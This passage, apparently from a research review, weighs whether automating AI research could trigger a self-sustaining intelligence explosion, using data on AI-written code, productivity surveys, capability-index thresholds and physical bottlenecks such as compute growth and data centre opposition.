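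Companies can avoid some of the wait by improving one model repeatedly after its main training run, or by shortening the runs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* notes that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. But a company can't use the same efficiency gain for both shorter runs and better models. If efficiency triples, it can train an equally good model in one month instead of three, or spend three months on a better one. Companies have mostly chosen better models, so past progress isn't a good guide to how well AI research would go with very short runs.

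### How much AI already speeds up research

AI now does a large share of the work inside the leading companies. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

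These figures don't translate directly into faster progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the work of building a model into engineering, which includes writing the code, and research. The code figures mostly measure engineering. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but AI makes it easy to write code of little value.

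In surveys, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People can easily misjudge how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

Even if staff really are four times as productive, overall progress speeds up by less, because experiments take as long as before. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would require gains about ten times as large as those it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) interprets this as staff working about 40 times as fast, and argues that five times would be enough. If the rate of progress is proportional to a fixed power of staff speed, a fourfold gain makes progress about 30 percent faster using the 40-fold figure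 and 80 percent faster using the fivefold figure. If staff provide a third of research input, as Ho and Whitfill assume, progress is 59 percent faster.

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up research enough to produce the next improvement sooner, so a one-time speed-up, however large, isn't sufficient. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more on that index than Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than the best Claude model of February 2025, when any benefit to engineers was still too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A fourfold gain over those 16 points comes to 9 percent a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain.

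This is the most useful calculation of its kind so far, but its conclusion depends heavily on *r*, which Cunningham and colleagues set at one. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold would be about 8 percent, and the fourfold gain would exceed it. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year in which AI became more useful, so the latest models probably add more per point than the early ones.

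Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. They point to METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will complete tasks that take a human expert several months, though Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative. Even then, whether the speed-up sustains itself will depend on *r* and on how much progress researchers can make without more chips.

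### Faster AI research and the physical world

An explosion in AI research would speed up some fields more than others. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) say advanced AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. But they expect the largest gains in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science. Particle physics and drug development need slow or expensive experiments, so they would speed up less. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), not Charles Jones, argues that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of its research tasks that AI does, how productive AI is at them and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are. By that reasoning, the same AI system could transform software but barely change cancer treatment for some years.

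Using a discovery can take longer than making it. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could help design a virus or a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. AI itself has had little effect on most businesses so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

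Estimates of how long the automation of physical work will lag behind that of mental work depend heavily on their assumptions. In an illustration from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025), replacing an hour of physical labour takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of mental labour. If global compute grows by 22 percent a year, AI takes over the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. But AI computing capacity has recently been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At that rate, AI would take over the physical work after about 15 years, even without more efficient robot software.

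That growth is itself a physical process and may not last. New chips need factories, and data centres need land, electricity and the consent of the people who live nearby. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.
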